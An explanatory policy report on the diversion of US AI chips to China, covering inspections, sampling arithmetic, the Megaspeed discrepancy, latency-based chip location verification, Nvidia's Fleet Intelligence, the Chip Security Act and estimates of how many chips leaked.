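Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had hidden tracking devices in selected shipments of AI servers that they considered likely to be diverted, mostly in the packaging and sometimes inside the servers. Trackers show where a shipment is without relying on the buyer, the forwarder or the paperwork. But agents use them only on shipments they already suspect, and smugglers know to look for them. A lost signal is also ambiguous, because the battery may have died or the server may be deep inside a building, though the last reported position is still useful evidence.

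### Visiting the site

An inspection can confirm that the chips arrived and are still there. It is also the most expensive check because it requires trained staff and travel. It also needs the operator's cooperation and, for American officials abroad, the host government's consent. When BIS agents visited Megaspeed in June 2025 and questioned its chief executive, Singaporean police accompanied them, according to a joint statement from the Justice and Commerce Departments (Department of Justice, 2026).

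On an earlier visit, in September 2024, a BIS official found Nvidia equipment still in its boxes at Megaspeed's Malaysian data centre. Officials feared that it would be shipped elsewhere after the inspection, and suspected that some chips had already gone to China, but had no conclusive evidence, according to *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic summary of reporting by The New York Times. A boxed server may be awaiting either installation or shipment elsewhere, and inspectors can find out which by recording its serial number and returning unannounced.

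Installed chips can also be diverted. An inspection proves only where a chip was that day, and it becomes weaker evidence of the chip's location over time. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relays a claim from unnamed sources that smugglers waited for chips meant for the Chinese company DeepSeek to pass inspection in foreign data centres, then dismantled the equipment and shipped it to China. Epoch AI cites another case, in which a broker's $120 million order was large enough to trigger a mandatory Nvidia inspection. Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips among those allegedly diverted.

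#### How many chips to check

An inspector does not need to examine every chip. Suppose that a fraction f of the chips on the seller's list has gone. The inspector picks n serial numbers at random from that list and asks to see those chips. Each one has a probability of 1 − f of being there, so the chance that all of them are there is (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one missing is therefore

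1 − (1 − f)^n

If 10% of the chips are missing, 29 checks give 1 − 0.9^29, or about 95%. Smaller gaps take more work to find:

| Share of chips missing | Checks for a 95% chance of finding a gap | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 37% | 7 | 10 |

The size of the site hardly matters, as long as it holds far more chips than the inspector checks. Twenty-nine checks work as well for 100,000 chips as for 10,000. But finding all 29 chips in place doesn't prove that the rest are there. If 5% of the site's chips were missing, the inspector would still find all 29 about 23% of the time, and 5% of Megaspeed's imports would be 6,800 chips.

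The formula also assumes that each chip goes missing independently. In practice, whole servers go missing, each with eight chips, so inspectors should count their sample in servers. An inspector who checks 29 chips by opening four servers has made only four independent checks, and the chance of detecting that 10% are missing falls to about 34%.

The arithmetic holds only if the inspector draws the sample from the sales records. If the operator chooses the sample, an operator who has lost a third of its chips can present 29 of the remaining ones every time, so the chance of finding the gap is zero. The chance is also zero if the inspector picks at random from the machines in the room, because the missing machines aren't there.

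Substitution causes a similar failure. The operator may replace a missing server with a dummy, as in the Super Micro case, or with a real server borrowed from another site. If the inspector detects a substitute with probability d, the chance of finding the gap becomes 1 − (1 − fd)^n. With 10% of the chips missing and an inspector who detects one substitute in ten, 29 checks have only a 25% chance of finding the gap. If the inspector only reads a sticker, d is close to zero. Switching the server on and reading the identity stored in each chip makes d much higher, and visiting all of an operator's sites on the same day prevents borrowing.

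### Matching serial numbers, and Megaspeed's 50,000 chips

Reconciliation means comparing the list of chips that sellers shipped with the list of chips that inspectors found. Comparing serial numbers reveals chips that were sold to the buyer but are missing, and chips that are present but that nobody sold to the buyer. Comparing only totals would miss both groups if they were the same size. Most of the effort goes into assembling the sellers' list, since the serial numbers may be spread across the manufacturer, several server makers and their distributors.

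The public figures for Megaspeed are only totals: at least 136,000 chips imported and about 86,000 catalogued by Nvidia on site. A trade-data company compiled the import figure from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records for 2023 to November 2025. The gap of about 50,000 chips is 37% of the imports. At that rate, a random sample of seven servers would probably have exposed the gap.

The gap means that more than a third of a very large purchase had no confirmed location on the public record. It does not show that the chips went to China or that anyone broke the law. Some may have been in storage, and Nvidia says it also inspected separate warehouses. Others may have arrived after Nvidia's visits. If the November shipment of 17,544 chips did, it would explain about a third of the gap. A chip can also appear twice in customs data if it enters Malaysia and later moves to Indonesia.

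The figures are also hard to reconcile. Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025), which summarises Bloomberg's investigation, says that more than half of the hardware was from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, but that Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand Blackwell chips at the data centres. If "more than half" refers to the number of chips, fewer than 68,000 were older models, and these plus a few thousand Blackwells fall short of 86,000. The share may refer to value instead. Either way, the Blackwells are the larger worry because they had no licensed route into China.

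Nvidia said in mid-November 2025 that its visits had confirmed the chips were "where they are supposed to be". A month later it said it had identified "substantially" all of the products and would visit again. It declined to say whether the chips in the warehouses accounted for the difference. According to Stanciuc, Nvidia told Washington it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia also declined to comment on this.

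Stanciuc also reports that Nvidia gave US officials a count of the chips Megaspeed had bought through its hardware partners that was 50,000 too low. It is unclear whether these are the same 50,000. If they are, Nvidia could have found every chip on its own list and still missed the rest, which would explain its confidence. An auditor should start from a list that neither the buyer nor the seller prepared.

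Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says that inspections by US and Malaysian authorities and by Nvidia found no violations, according to NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened*. The company also told NDTV Profit that it is considering legal action over misleading reports. The criminal investigation is still open, and prosecutors have announced no charges. When BIS put Megaspeed and six linked companies on the Entity List, it cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS did not state in the rule that a diversion had occurred.

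Investigators could largely settle the matter using serial numbers. They would need the numbers from every supplier, including Aivres, and would then need to check them against the chips at every site and warehouse within a short period. Megaspeed would have to show a lawful sale, return or disposal for any chip still missing.

### Informants and Chinese records

Informants can expose leaks without anyone inspecting a buyer. They can also reveal what the people involved intended, which is hard to infer from a missing server alone. CNAS recommended that Congress pay people who report export violations, through a programme modelled on the Securities and Exchange Commission's, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. This would cost the government little because offenders' penalties would fund the rewards. Someone would still have to check each tip, because an informant may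 be mistaken or have a grudge.

Chinese public universities and institutes post tenders and contracts, which may name the chips they are buying. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (July 2026) examined contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026 and found at least 56 restricted American-designed chips worth about $1.7 million. Many were hard to notice because they were part of large orders covering numerous products and suppliers. The sellers were often regional firms with no established licence to sell Nvidia products.

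These records are more useful for identifying buyers and middlemen than for dating a leak. One contract in the study is for four A100s, a chip that Nvidia could sell freely in China until 2022, so they could be old stock. Another document is a tender with no winner yet, which shows only that a university wanted the chips. Private companies do not have to publish tenders. The 56 chips are about a thousandth of the Megaspeed gap, and C4ADS says that its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

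Costello (2026), writing for the data company WireScreen, analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and traced 374 companies involved in supplying restricted chips. Tax records can be stronger evidence than tenders because they document a sale. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs* describes invoices showing that Sharetronic, a Chinese server company, sold about 300 servers to a subsidiary for $92 million. The invoices did not show which chips the servers held or where they came from, but every chip option for those server models was under US export control at the time.

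### The agency's money and staff

BIS had a budget of $191 million in 2025, according to CNAS. Congress has since added $44 million, bringing it to about $235 million. The administration has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for fiscal 2027. Gerut reports that the request would double the workforce devoted to export controls.

CyberScoop's *We’re only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg* puts federal spending on policing export controls at $122 million in 2025, less than a quarter of the value of the servers that the Super Micro defendants allegedly diverted in a few weeks. Only part of that money pays for investigators, and it also covers policing much more than AI chips, including parts for Russian weapons.

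In 2024 BIS had roughly a dozen export control officers stationed outside the United States, each covering several countries, and the new funding provides for officers in Taiwan and Finland. A staff that size can visit only a small share of the data centres that buy controlled chips, and most of the checking falls to the companies that profit from the sales. Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that it would appoint a chief compliance officer and require buyers outside the United States to run software that reports where their servers are.

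## Verifying where a chip is

If an AI chip is running and connected to the internet, its owner can show roughly where it is without a visit from an inspector. A server in a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip must be nearby. Repeating the check costs almost nothing, so it can cover every chip on a seller's list, whereas an inspector can usually check only a sample.

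### Timing a reply

A research organisation set out the method for AI chips in 2024 (the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), *Location Verification for AI Chips*). It relies on attestation, a signed statement from a chip that proves which chip it is and what software it runs. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key and keeps a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check a signature, but only the secret key can produce one. A single check has four steps:

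1. A trusted server in a known place generates a fresh random number, called a challenge, sends it to the chip and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the challenge with its secret key and sends the signature back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the public key for that chip.
4. The server converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the answer in advance or replay an old one. The signature shows that the answer came from the right chip rather than another computer.

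The signal has to reach the chip and return within the measured time t, so the chip's distance from the server is at most

c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond (ms). Suppose that a server in Singapore gets a reply after 4 ms. The chip is then within 300 × 4 / 2 = 600 km. Kuala Lumpur is about 300 km from Singapore, so the chip could be in either city. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, and a reply from there would take at least 2 × 2,600 / 300, or about 17 ms. The server has ruled out Shenzhen without learning exactly where the chip is. A second server in Kuala Lumpur could narrow the area, because a reply there in under 2 ms would rule out Singapore.

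Real replies are slower than this. Light in an optical fibre covers only about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply from Shenzhen over a straight cable would take 26 ms. The time the chip spends signing adds to the delay, and each extra millisecond adds 150 km to the maximum distance.

### Why delay cannot make a chip look nearer

An operator can delay a reply or route it indirectly, which increases the maximum distance the server calculates and may make the chip appear farther away than it is. To make the chip appear nearer than it is, the operator would have to send the reply faster than light. A quick reply therefore proves that the chip is close to the server, but a slow reply could come from a chip nearby or far away. IAPS recommends a strict time limit, under which a chip that replies late has only failed to show that it is outside the restricted area.

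This protection disappears if the server assumes that signals travel slower than light. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, a post on the forum LessWrong, allows 0.03 ms per kilometre, so a 6 ms reply would put the chip within 100 km. But a chip 600 km away could answer in 6 ms over a direct private fibre. If the server assumes the speed of light, it can conclude only that the chip is within 900 km, which is less informative, but no operator can falsify it.

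Systems that estimate a chip's most likely position, instead of its maximum distance, are also easier to fool. They combine the delays to several servers, so an operator can shift the estimate by slowing the replies. IAPS cites an experiment in which this moved the apparent position by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection. An intruder who takes over the servers can also shift the estimate by reporting false times. In another study IAPS cites, controlling a third of the servers was enough to shift it by about 700 km.

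### The key has to stay in the chip

If someone copies the secret key from a chip in Shenzhen into an ordinary computer in Singapore, the computer can answer within 4 ms with a valid signature, and the server will calculate that the chip is near Singapore. Relaying the challenge to Shenzhen instead would not work, because the reply would take at least 17 ms.

A smuggler has the chip in hand and can take as long as necessary to attack it. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access might be able to extract the key. Each chip has its own key, so disguising thousands of chips would be slow for a smuggler who had to open them one at a time. A software flaw that exposed the keys of a whole chip generation would be much worse. IAPS leaves open how well current chips would resist such attacks.

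Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by the small physical differences that manufacturing leaves between chips of the same model, some of which a program can measure. Their method identified previously measured chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

Attestation would also expose dummies like those in the Super Micro case, because a dummy has no key to sign with. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests that inspectors check serial numbers first and then request a signature from powered-on chips.

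### Slow replies, sparse servers and silent chips

Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. Moscow and New York are 7,500 km apart, but in an example from IAPS, a message between them passed through Stockholm and Munich and covered about 11,050 km. In IAPS's data, the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 ms, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul as Shanghai is.

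After some experiments with real delays, IAPS estimated that a limit based on the speed of light might fail properly located chips more than half the time. If congestion is the cause, the server can repeat the check and use the fastest reply, since one fast reply is enough proof. Repeating the check does not help when the cable takes a long route, so a server closer to the chip is needed, ideally in the same city.

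The number of servers needed depends on how far the chips are from restricted territory:

| Server | Place to rule out | Distance | Reply must arrive within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Hainan, a Chinese island nearer than Shenzhen | 2,000 km | 13 ms |
| Seoul | Qingdao, China | 600 km | 4 ms |
| Gdansk, Poland | Kaliningrad, Russia | 100 km | 0.7 ms |

A chip in Gdansk might exceed its time limit just because of how long it takes to sign. IAPS estimates that Africa, Australia, western Europe and the Americas would each need only a few servers, while eastern Europe and parts of Asia might need one for every major city or subregion.

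A chip that is switched off or disconnected does not reply. Avellar and Grunewald note that the method cannot detect diversion during shipping or storage, so it would not have helped with the boxed equipment that an official found at Megaspeed's Malaysian site. A smuggler can also run chips in China and block them from responding to challenges, which avoids the need to fake a location as long as nobody investigates the missing replies.

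For this reason IAPS recommends pairing the check with a central register of chips and their declared locations. If every registered chip has to respond by a certain date, investigators can list those that did not. Some will be broken, in storage, or in data centres that stay offline for security reasons, but investigators can still use the list to decide which owners to question first.

Avellar and Grunewald also propose a check that needs no internet connection. The US government would pick serial numbers at random and require the owners to send those chips to the nearest American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. An owner who had moved a chip to another country would find it hard to return it in time. Occasional requests would add little work for data centres, because they already remove chips that break. One American supercomputing centre replaces about 0.45% of its A100s and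 H100s each year. Embassies would need secure storage and trained staff.

### Satellite positioning and internet addresses

IAPS puts the error of satellite positioning such as GPS at about 3 to 100 metres, compared with 10 to 1,000 km for signal delay. But GPS signals may not reach chips inside a data centre. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), owners would probably have to install antennas for satellite-based checks. Civilian GPS signals also have no encryption to show that they are genuine, and researchers have built equipment for about $200 that imitates them.

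An internet address is easy to collect because every connected server has one. Public databases match addresses to places, but traffic sent through a virtual private network appears to come from the location of the network's exit server. A reported address can reveal a careless owner or an honest mistake, but an owner who wants to hide a chip can easily change it.

Both methods depend on information that the owner can replace. A delay check also uses the owner's equipment, but the trusted server does the timing, and the owner can't shorten the signal's journey. The check is less precise, but it doesn't need much precision because export licences usually depend on the country, not the street address.

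### Prototypes and one field test

Researchers have already built a basic version of location verification for Nvidia's H100, according to Avellar and Grunewald. It needs no new part in the chip. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes Grunewald as saying that modern chips can already prove their identity cryptographically and that the remaining work is mostly software and a network of servers.

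IAPS estimated in 2024 that a system to check that chips are not in restricted countries would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald's estimate is higher, at up to $1 million for the chips' software plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. The top of that range is less than the price of 50 servers like those Earthmade allegedly bought.

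There is little public evidence on accuracy. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a test on rented chips that used 167 servers from RIPE, a public internet-measurement network. The test placed an Nvidia V100, an older chip, within 270 km of its declared site and located a newer B200 to within 44 km. An error of 270 km is small enough to tell Singapore from Shenzhen, but too large to tell it reliably from Kuala Lumpur.

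The test also rejected all 11 decoys, but a method that missed 24% of decoys would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 11. The technique identifies a chip by timing differences between its processing blocks instead of by a secret key, and its developers describe its guarantees as weaker than those of a key. They intend it for cooperative data centres, since an uncooperative one can slow its replies or stop answering. The test therefore shows that the timing works over the real internet, but not that the method would catch a determined smuggler.

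### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia disclosed its own location software in December 2025. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the software used the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers to estimate which country a chip was in. Nvidia released Fleet Intelligence, its free monitoring software, in May 2026. The product's main everyday use is to show data-centre operators which chips are idle, overheating or failing.

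The operator installs a small program on each server. It reads data from the chips without changing how they work and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* explains that the service can also confirm that a chip's firmware (its built-in control software) is approved. The program's code is public, so operators can see what it collects.

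Nvidia Fleet Intelligence covers three generations of chips but includes cryptographic attestation only for the newer two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). For H100s and H200s, which belong to the oldest generation, an auditor would have less assurance that a report came from the chip it names.

At first, Nvidia let its customers choose whether to enrol. In early November 2026, Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in South-East Asia would have to enrol to become official Nvidia partners. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* notes that partners get preferred access to scarce chips, and that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer who uses the software. On 30 November, Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies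 whose main business is renting out AI computing power) outside the United States.

TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia has not said when neoclouds must comply, how it will check locations during audits, or what will happen to a company that refuses. A buyer who plans to send chips to China can choose not to install the software, so the requirement will help only if Nvidia follows up on chips that never report.

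### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require some kind of check. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in May 2025. The original House text (U.S. House of Representatives, *Chip Security Act*, 2025) would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification in every chip the bill covers.

The bill has since become more flexible. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a new version by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. The department would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to show reliably whether someone had illegally diverted a chip, as far as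 practicable with the techniques available when the law takes effect.

Timing a chip's replies is only one way to meet that requirement. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections and signed statements from companies as alternatives. The Commerce Department would choose the method and could pick the weakest. A company's signed statement that all its chips are present adds little to the end-user statements that smugglers already fake. Rehman also objects that the bill asks for inspections that are "periodic" instead of random, which could give an operator time to prepare.

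The Act was not yet law in early December 2026. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill with few changes. Congress still had to publish and pass the final text. The defence bill has passed every year for half a century, so the Act's chances were good.

### Whether the check would make chips less secure

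Supporters argue that the check is cheap and uses existing chip features. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an American advocacy group, says a software update would be enough and would not add weaknesses to the hardware. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff had privately told him the opposite, though never in writing. Newsroom America reports that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this.

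Nvidia now sells location software, which is strong evidence that verifying a chip's location is feasible. But no published test shows how often the method would wrongly fail compliant chips across a large fleet, or how well it would work against an owner who tried to defeat it.

Other opponents worry about security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location features could give attackers a new way into the systems that depend on these chips. The risk is greater with a program that continually sends data to an outside company than with a chip that only signs random numbers, which exposes very little. Location records are also sensitive, since they would show where a company or country keeps its computing power.

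Customers may also lose trust in American chips. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20 chips it sold in China, citing American proposals for location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors, which are hidden means of access or control. Chinese officials have also warned the company against adding tracking features, according to Vietnam Star. Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy domestic chips, so its warnings may not be purely about security. But data centre operators in friendly countries could reasonably ask what a foreign manufacturer can do to their machines besides track them.

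### Locating a chip and switching it off

Much of the mistrust concerns remote disabling, often called a kill switch. To report its location, a chip only needs to sign a challenge. Remote disabling would require the manufacturer to design the chip to stop on command, or to stop unless someone regularly renewed its permission to run. Nvidia says its chips have no such mechanism. The committee's version of the Act doesn't require one, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

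Mistakes would also do far more harm if failing a location check automatically shut the chip down. A congested network could make a chip fail wrongly and halt a hospital's or a bank's computers, whereas without shutdown the owner would only have to answer some questions. At the failure rate IAPS feared, automatic shutdown would be unworkable. An attacker who took control of the disabling system could switch off whole data centres, while one who took control of the location system could steal or falsify records.

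A smuggled chip works just as well if it never answers a location challenge, so IAPS mentions disabling or slowing chips whose location nobody can verify as a possible later step. A chip that needed regular permission to run would stop without it. The restriction would work only if owners could not replace or alter the software that enforces it, and smugglers would have a strong reason to try.

### Who is using the chip

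A chip in Kuala Lumpur gives the same reply to a location check whether its user is a Malaysian university or a company in Shanghai that rents it remotely. Attestation can confirm that the chip is genuine and its firmware is unaltered, but this doesn't identify the customer. Every chip in a data centre could therefore pass a location check even if the data centre broke the November 2026 limit on rental to Chinese companies.

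To find out who is using the chips, someone has to examine the data centre's customer records. Avellar and Grunewald propose audits of how much computing power a provider has allocated to each customer. An auditor could compare those allocations with contracts and payments, then check who owns the customers. The provider would have to open its records, and a customer could still hide behind a front company, as chip buyers have done.

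## Estimating how many chips have leaked

Smugglers don't publish their sales, so researchers have to estimate from partial evidence how many controlled chips have reached China. One way is to start from the cases that investigators and journalists have found, then scale up for those they missed. Another is to count the sellers inside China and multiply by how much each one sells. Epoch AI used both methods in an April 2026 study. Every smuggled chip has to leave the lawful supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

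The study counts in H100-equivalents, a unit of computing power equal to one Nvidia H100. A B200 counts as about 2.5. The results run to the end of 2025:

| Starting point | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Known diversions | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale market in China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Both combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

These figures come from a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and calculates the total. Half of the simulated totals fall below the median, and 90% fall within the range.

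A total of 660,000 leaked chips would provide about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's. This total excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### Scaling up from known cases

Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions in 2024 and 2025 comes to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Super Micro case accounts for 141,000 H100-equivalents and the chips missing from Megaspeed's sites for 111,000, together almost 90% of the total. The other ten cases range from six chips, in a case involving a college student, to 10,000.

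The study first discounts the list for error. It treats the reports as about 80% accurate overall, counts between half and all of the Super Micro servers, and counts anywhere from none to all of the missing Megaspeed chips. It then divides by the detection rate, which here means the share of all smuggled chips that appear in a known case:

total = known chips / detection rate

If 100,000 diverted chips are known, the total depends on the rate as follows:

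| Detection rate | Total |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000,000 |
| 25% | 400,000 |
| 33% | about 300,000 |
| 60% | about 167,000 |
| 80% | 125,000 |

Epoch AI uses a median of about 25%. Its main text gives a 90% range of 10% to 80%, but a footnote gives 10% to 60%. This discrepancy has a fairly small effect, since lowering the percentage from 80% to 60% raises the total by only 42,000. The low end of the range matters much more, because lowering the percentage from 25% to 10% raises the total by 600,000.

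If the study's total is 530,000 H100-equivalents and 25% were detected, about 130,000 are known. This implies that the study discounted the 282,000 alleged in its list by more than half.

### Where the 25% comes from

Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI instead uses detection rates for other crimes, citing 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling because chip smuggling involves financial fraud. It also points out that catching a repeat offender reveals earlier shipments, so investigators can detect smuggled chips long after failing to stop them.

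That is a good reason to expect a higher rate than for drugs, but it isn't enough to estimate how much higher. Using the fraud rate instead of the tax rate would cut the total by about a quarter.

The rate in the formula must also be the share of chips detected, which can be very different from the share of smugglers caught. Suppose one smuggler moves 100,000 chips and nine others move 1,000 each. If investigators catch only the first, they have found 10% of the smugglers but 92% of the chips. Dividing 100,000 by 10% would then give a total of a million chips instead of the true 109,000. A rate based on counts of offenders will make the total too high if large schemes are easier to notice, but could make it too low if large buyers have better cover.

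The rate also rises over time as old cases surface. Greg Lui was arrested in October 2026 over servers that customers had paid for in 2024, and his case is not on the April list. At $35,000 a chip, his alleged $300 million in sales would be about 8,600 H100s, or 3% of the list's total.

Investigators could measure the detection rate directly if they had serial numbers from chips found in China. They would check how many of those chips came from sales linked to a known smuggling case. If 50 out of 200 did, the detection rate would be about 25%. The sample would have to be representative, which is difficult when smugglers swap labels, but even a rough result would be better evidence than a detection rate for tax evasion.

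### If the two largest cases shrink

Most of the list is still unproven. Prosecutors identify only $510 million of the $2.5 billion in Super Micro servers as diverted, but they say most of the servers went to China, so the study counts at least half. The missing Megaspeed chips may not have reached China.

The table applies the same 25% detection rate to three readings of the list, without Epoch AI's other discounts:

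| What counts as diverted | Known H100-equivalents | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Every allegation in full | 282,000 | 1.1 million |
| Only $510 million of the Super Micro servers | 170,000 | 680,000 |
| The same, and no Megaspeed chips | 59,000 | 235,000 |

The estimate changes almost fivefold depending on how one interprets two cases. Willy Sun's guilty plea, which came after the study, supports including the Super Micro servers but doesn't establish how many arrived.

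The types of chip are also partly guesswork. The study assumes that half of the Super Micro chips and 80% of the missing Megaspeed chips were B200s. If all of the Super Micro chips were H100s, the estimate for that case would fall from 141,000 to 80,000 H100-equivalents.

### Counting sellers in China

Chinese vendors are easier to count than smugglers because they can advertise these chips openly. In July 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them. A month later The New York Times found nearly 100 shops and spoke to 11.

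CNAS used this kind of reporting in its 2025 paper, and Epoch AI follows the paper's approach. The paper assumes between 38 and 150 vendors, each selling between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. At the lowest sales rate, 70 vendors would sell about 14,000 chips a year, and at the highest, 840,000. The geometric midpoints of the two ranges give about 75 vendors selling 1,560 chips a year each, or 117,000 in total. This is fairly close to the paper's median of 140,000 chips for 2024, which also allows for a second route through cloud companies set up as fronts.

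The sales figures are the weak part of the estimate. Press reports suggested an average of only about 200 chips per vendor per year, at the bottom of the assumed range. The higher values allow for a few much larger deals, of 2,000 to 4,800 chips. CNAS acknowledges that reporters are more likely to hear about large deals, but also that the most professional smugglers may avoid reporters altogether.

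CNAS's own search of three Chinese websites found 57 listings for servers and 75 for individual chips. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for individual chip listings. Applying those averages to all the listings gives 98,400 chips. However, the stock figures came from only some of the listings on one site, and CNAS calls the data "patchy and likely unreliable". Some listings were probably fake, and brokers could advertise chips that they would order only after a customer paid.

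Prices also give some indication of the supply of smuggled chips. CNAS found reports that smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones in the United States and arrived within weeks, which suggests that supply was plentiful in 2024. Epoch AI puts resale prices at up to twice what the manufacturer charges, which would suggest scarcer supply.

For 2025, Epoch AI widens its range for the number of vendors to between 20 and 200. It also allows for larger sales between April and July, when the United States had restricted the H20. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of chips were smuggled in that period, including about $400 million through one seller, Gate of the Era. Epoch AI then adds chips that bypass brokers, assuming that about 82% of smuggled chips go through brokers.

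Some chips may be counted twice, because a broker may sell to another broker or run several online shops. The Financial Times' total may also include servers from the Super Micro case, but this overlap doesn't inflate the combined estimate, because the study averages its two results instead of adding them.

### What averaging does to the range

Epoch AI averages simulated totals from the two methods to get its combined estimate, giving more weight to known diversions. Averaging narrows the range because an extreme total from one method is usually paired with an ordinary one from the other. This narrowing is justified only if the two methods' errors are independent.

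A more cautious approach would treat the estimates as competing answers and draw each simulated total from one or the other. That would put the low end of the range between 180,000 and 230,000, instead of 290,000, and the high end between 1.6 million and 2.3 million. Epoch AI says that more than 300,000 H100-equivalents almost certainly reached China. But if its diversion estimate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, that estimate alone implies about a 20% chance that the total was lower.

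### Why three similar estimates are weaker than they look

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates that 452,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled in. Epoch AI dates this estimate to April 2025, but it must be later, since it takes account of the Super Micro charges of March 2026. The three estimates compare as follows in H100-equivalents, using Epoch AI's conversion of the CNAS chip count:

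| Period | Estimate | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 312,000 | 176,000 to 565,000 |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 480,000 | 189,000 to 1.3 million |
| Total | ChinaTalk | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Total | Epoch AI | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

Part of the difference comes from assumptions about which chips were smuggled. For 2025, Epoch AI's median estimate is about 30% higher than ChinaTalk's in number of chips but 54% higher in computing power, because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips were Blackwells.

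The overlap between the ranges is weak confirmation because the estimates share data and methods. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS and built a similar simulation for 2025. Epoch AI took its vendor numbers and most of its sales range from CNAS. If CNAS overestimated what a typical vendor sells, all three estimates would be too high. The estimates also depend on the same news. For example, ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Super Micro charges became public.

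ChinaTalk estimated that China had access to computing power equal to 2.8 million H100s, including rented chips abroad. Its one separate check was a colleague's estimate of what Chinese models would need, which came to nearly the same figure. But smuggled chips make up only about 16% of that total. Doubling them would raise it to about 3.3 million, well within ChinaTalk's range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million, so the check is weak evidence about how many chips were smuggled.

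### Nvidia's position

In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia CEO Sees No Evidence of AI Chip Diversion Into China* (2025) reports that he thought the hardware was too large to smuggle easily and that customers monitored themselves. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China* (2025) reports his example of a Grace Blackwell system, which weighs nearly two tonnes. A letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), also cites a denial from November 2025.

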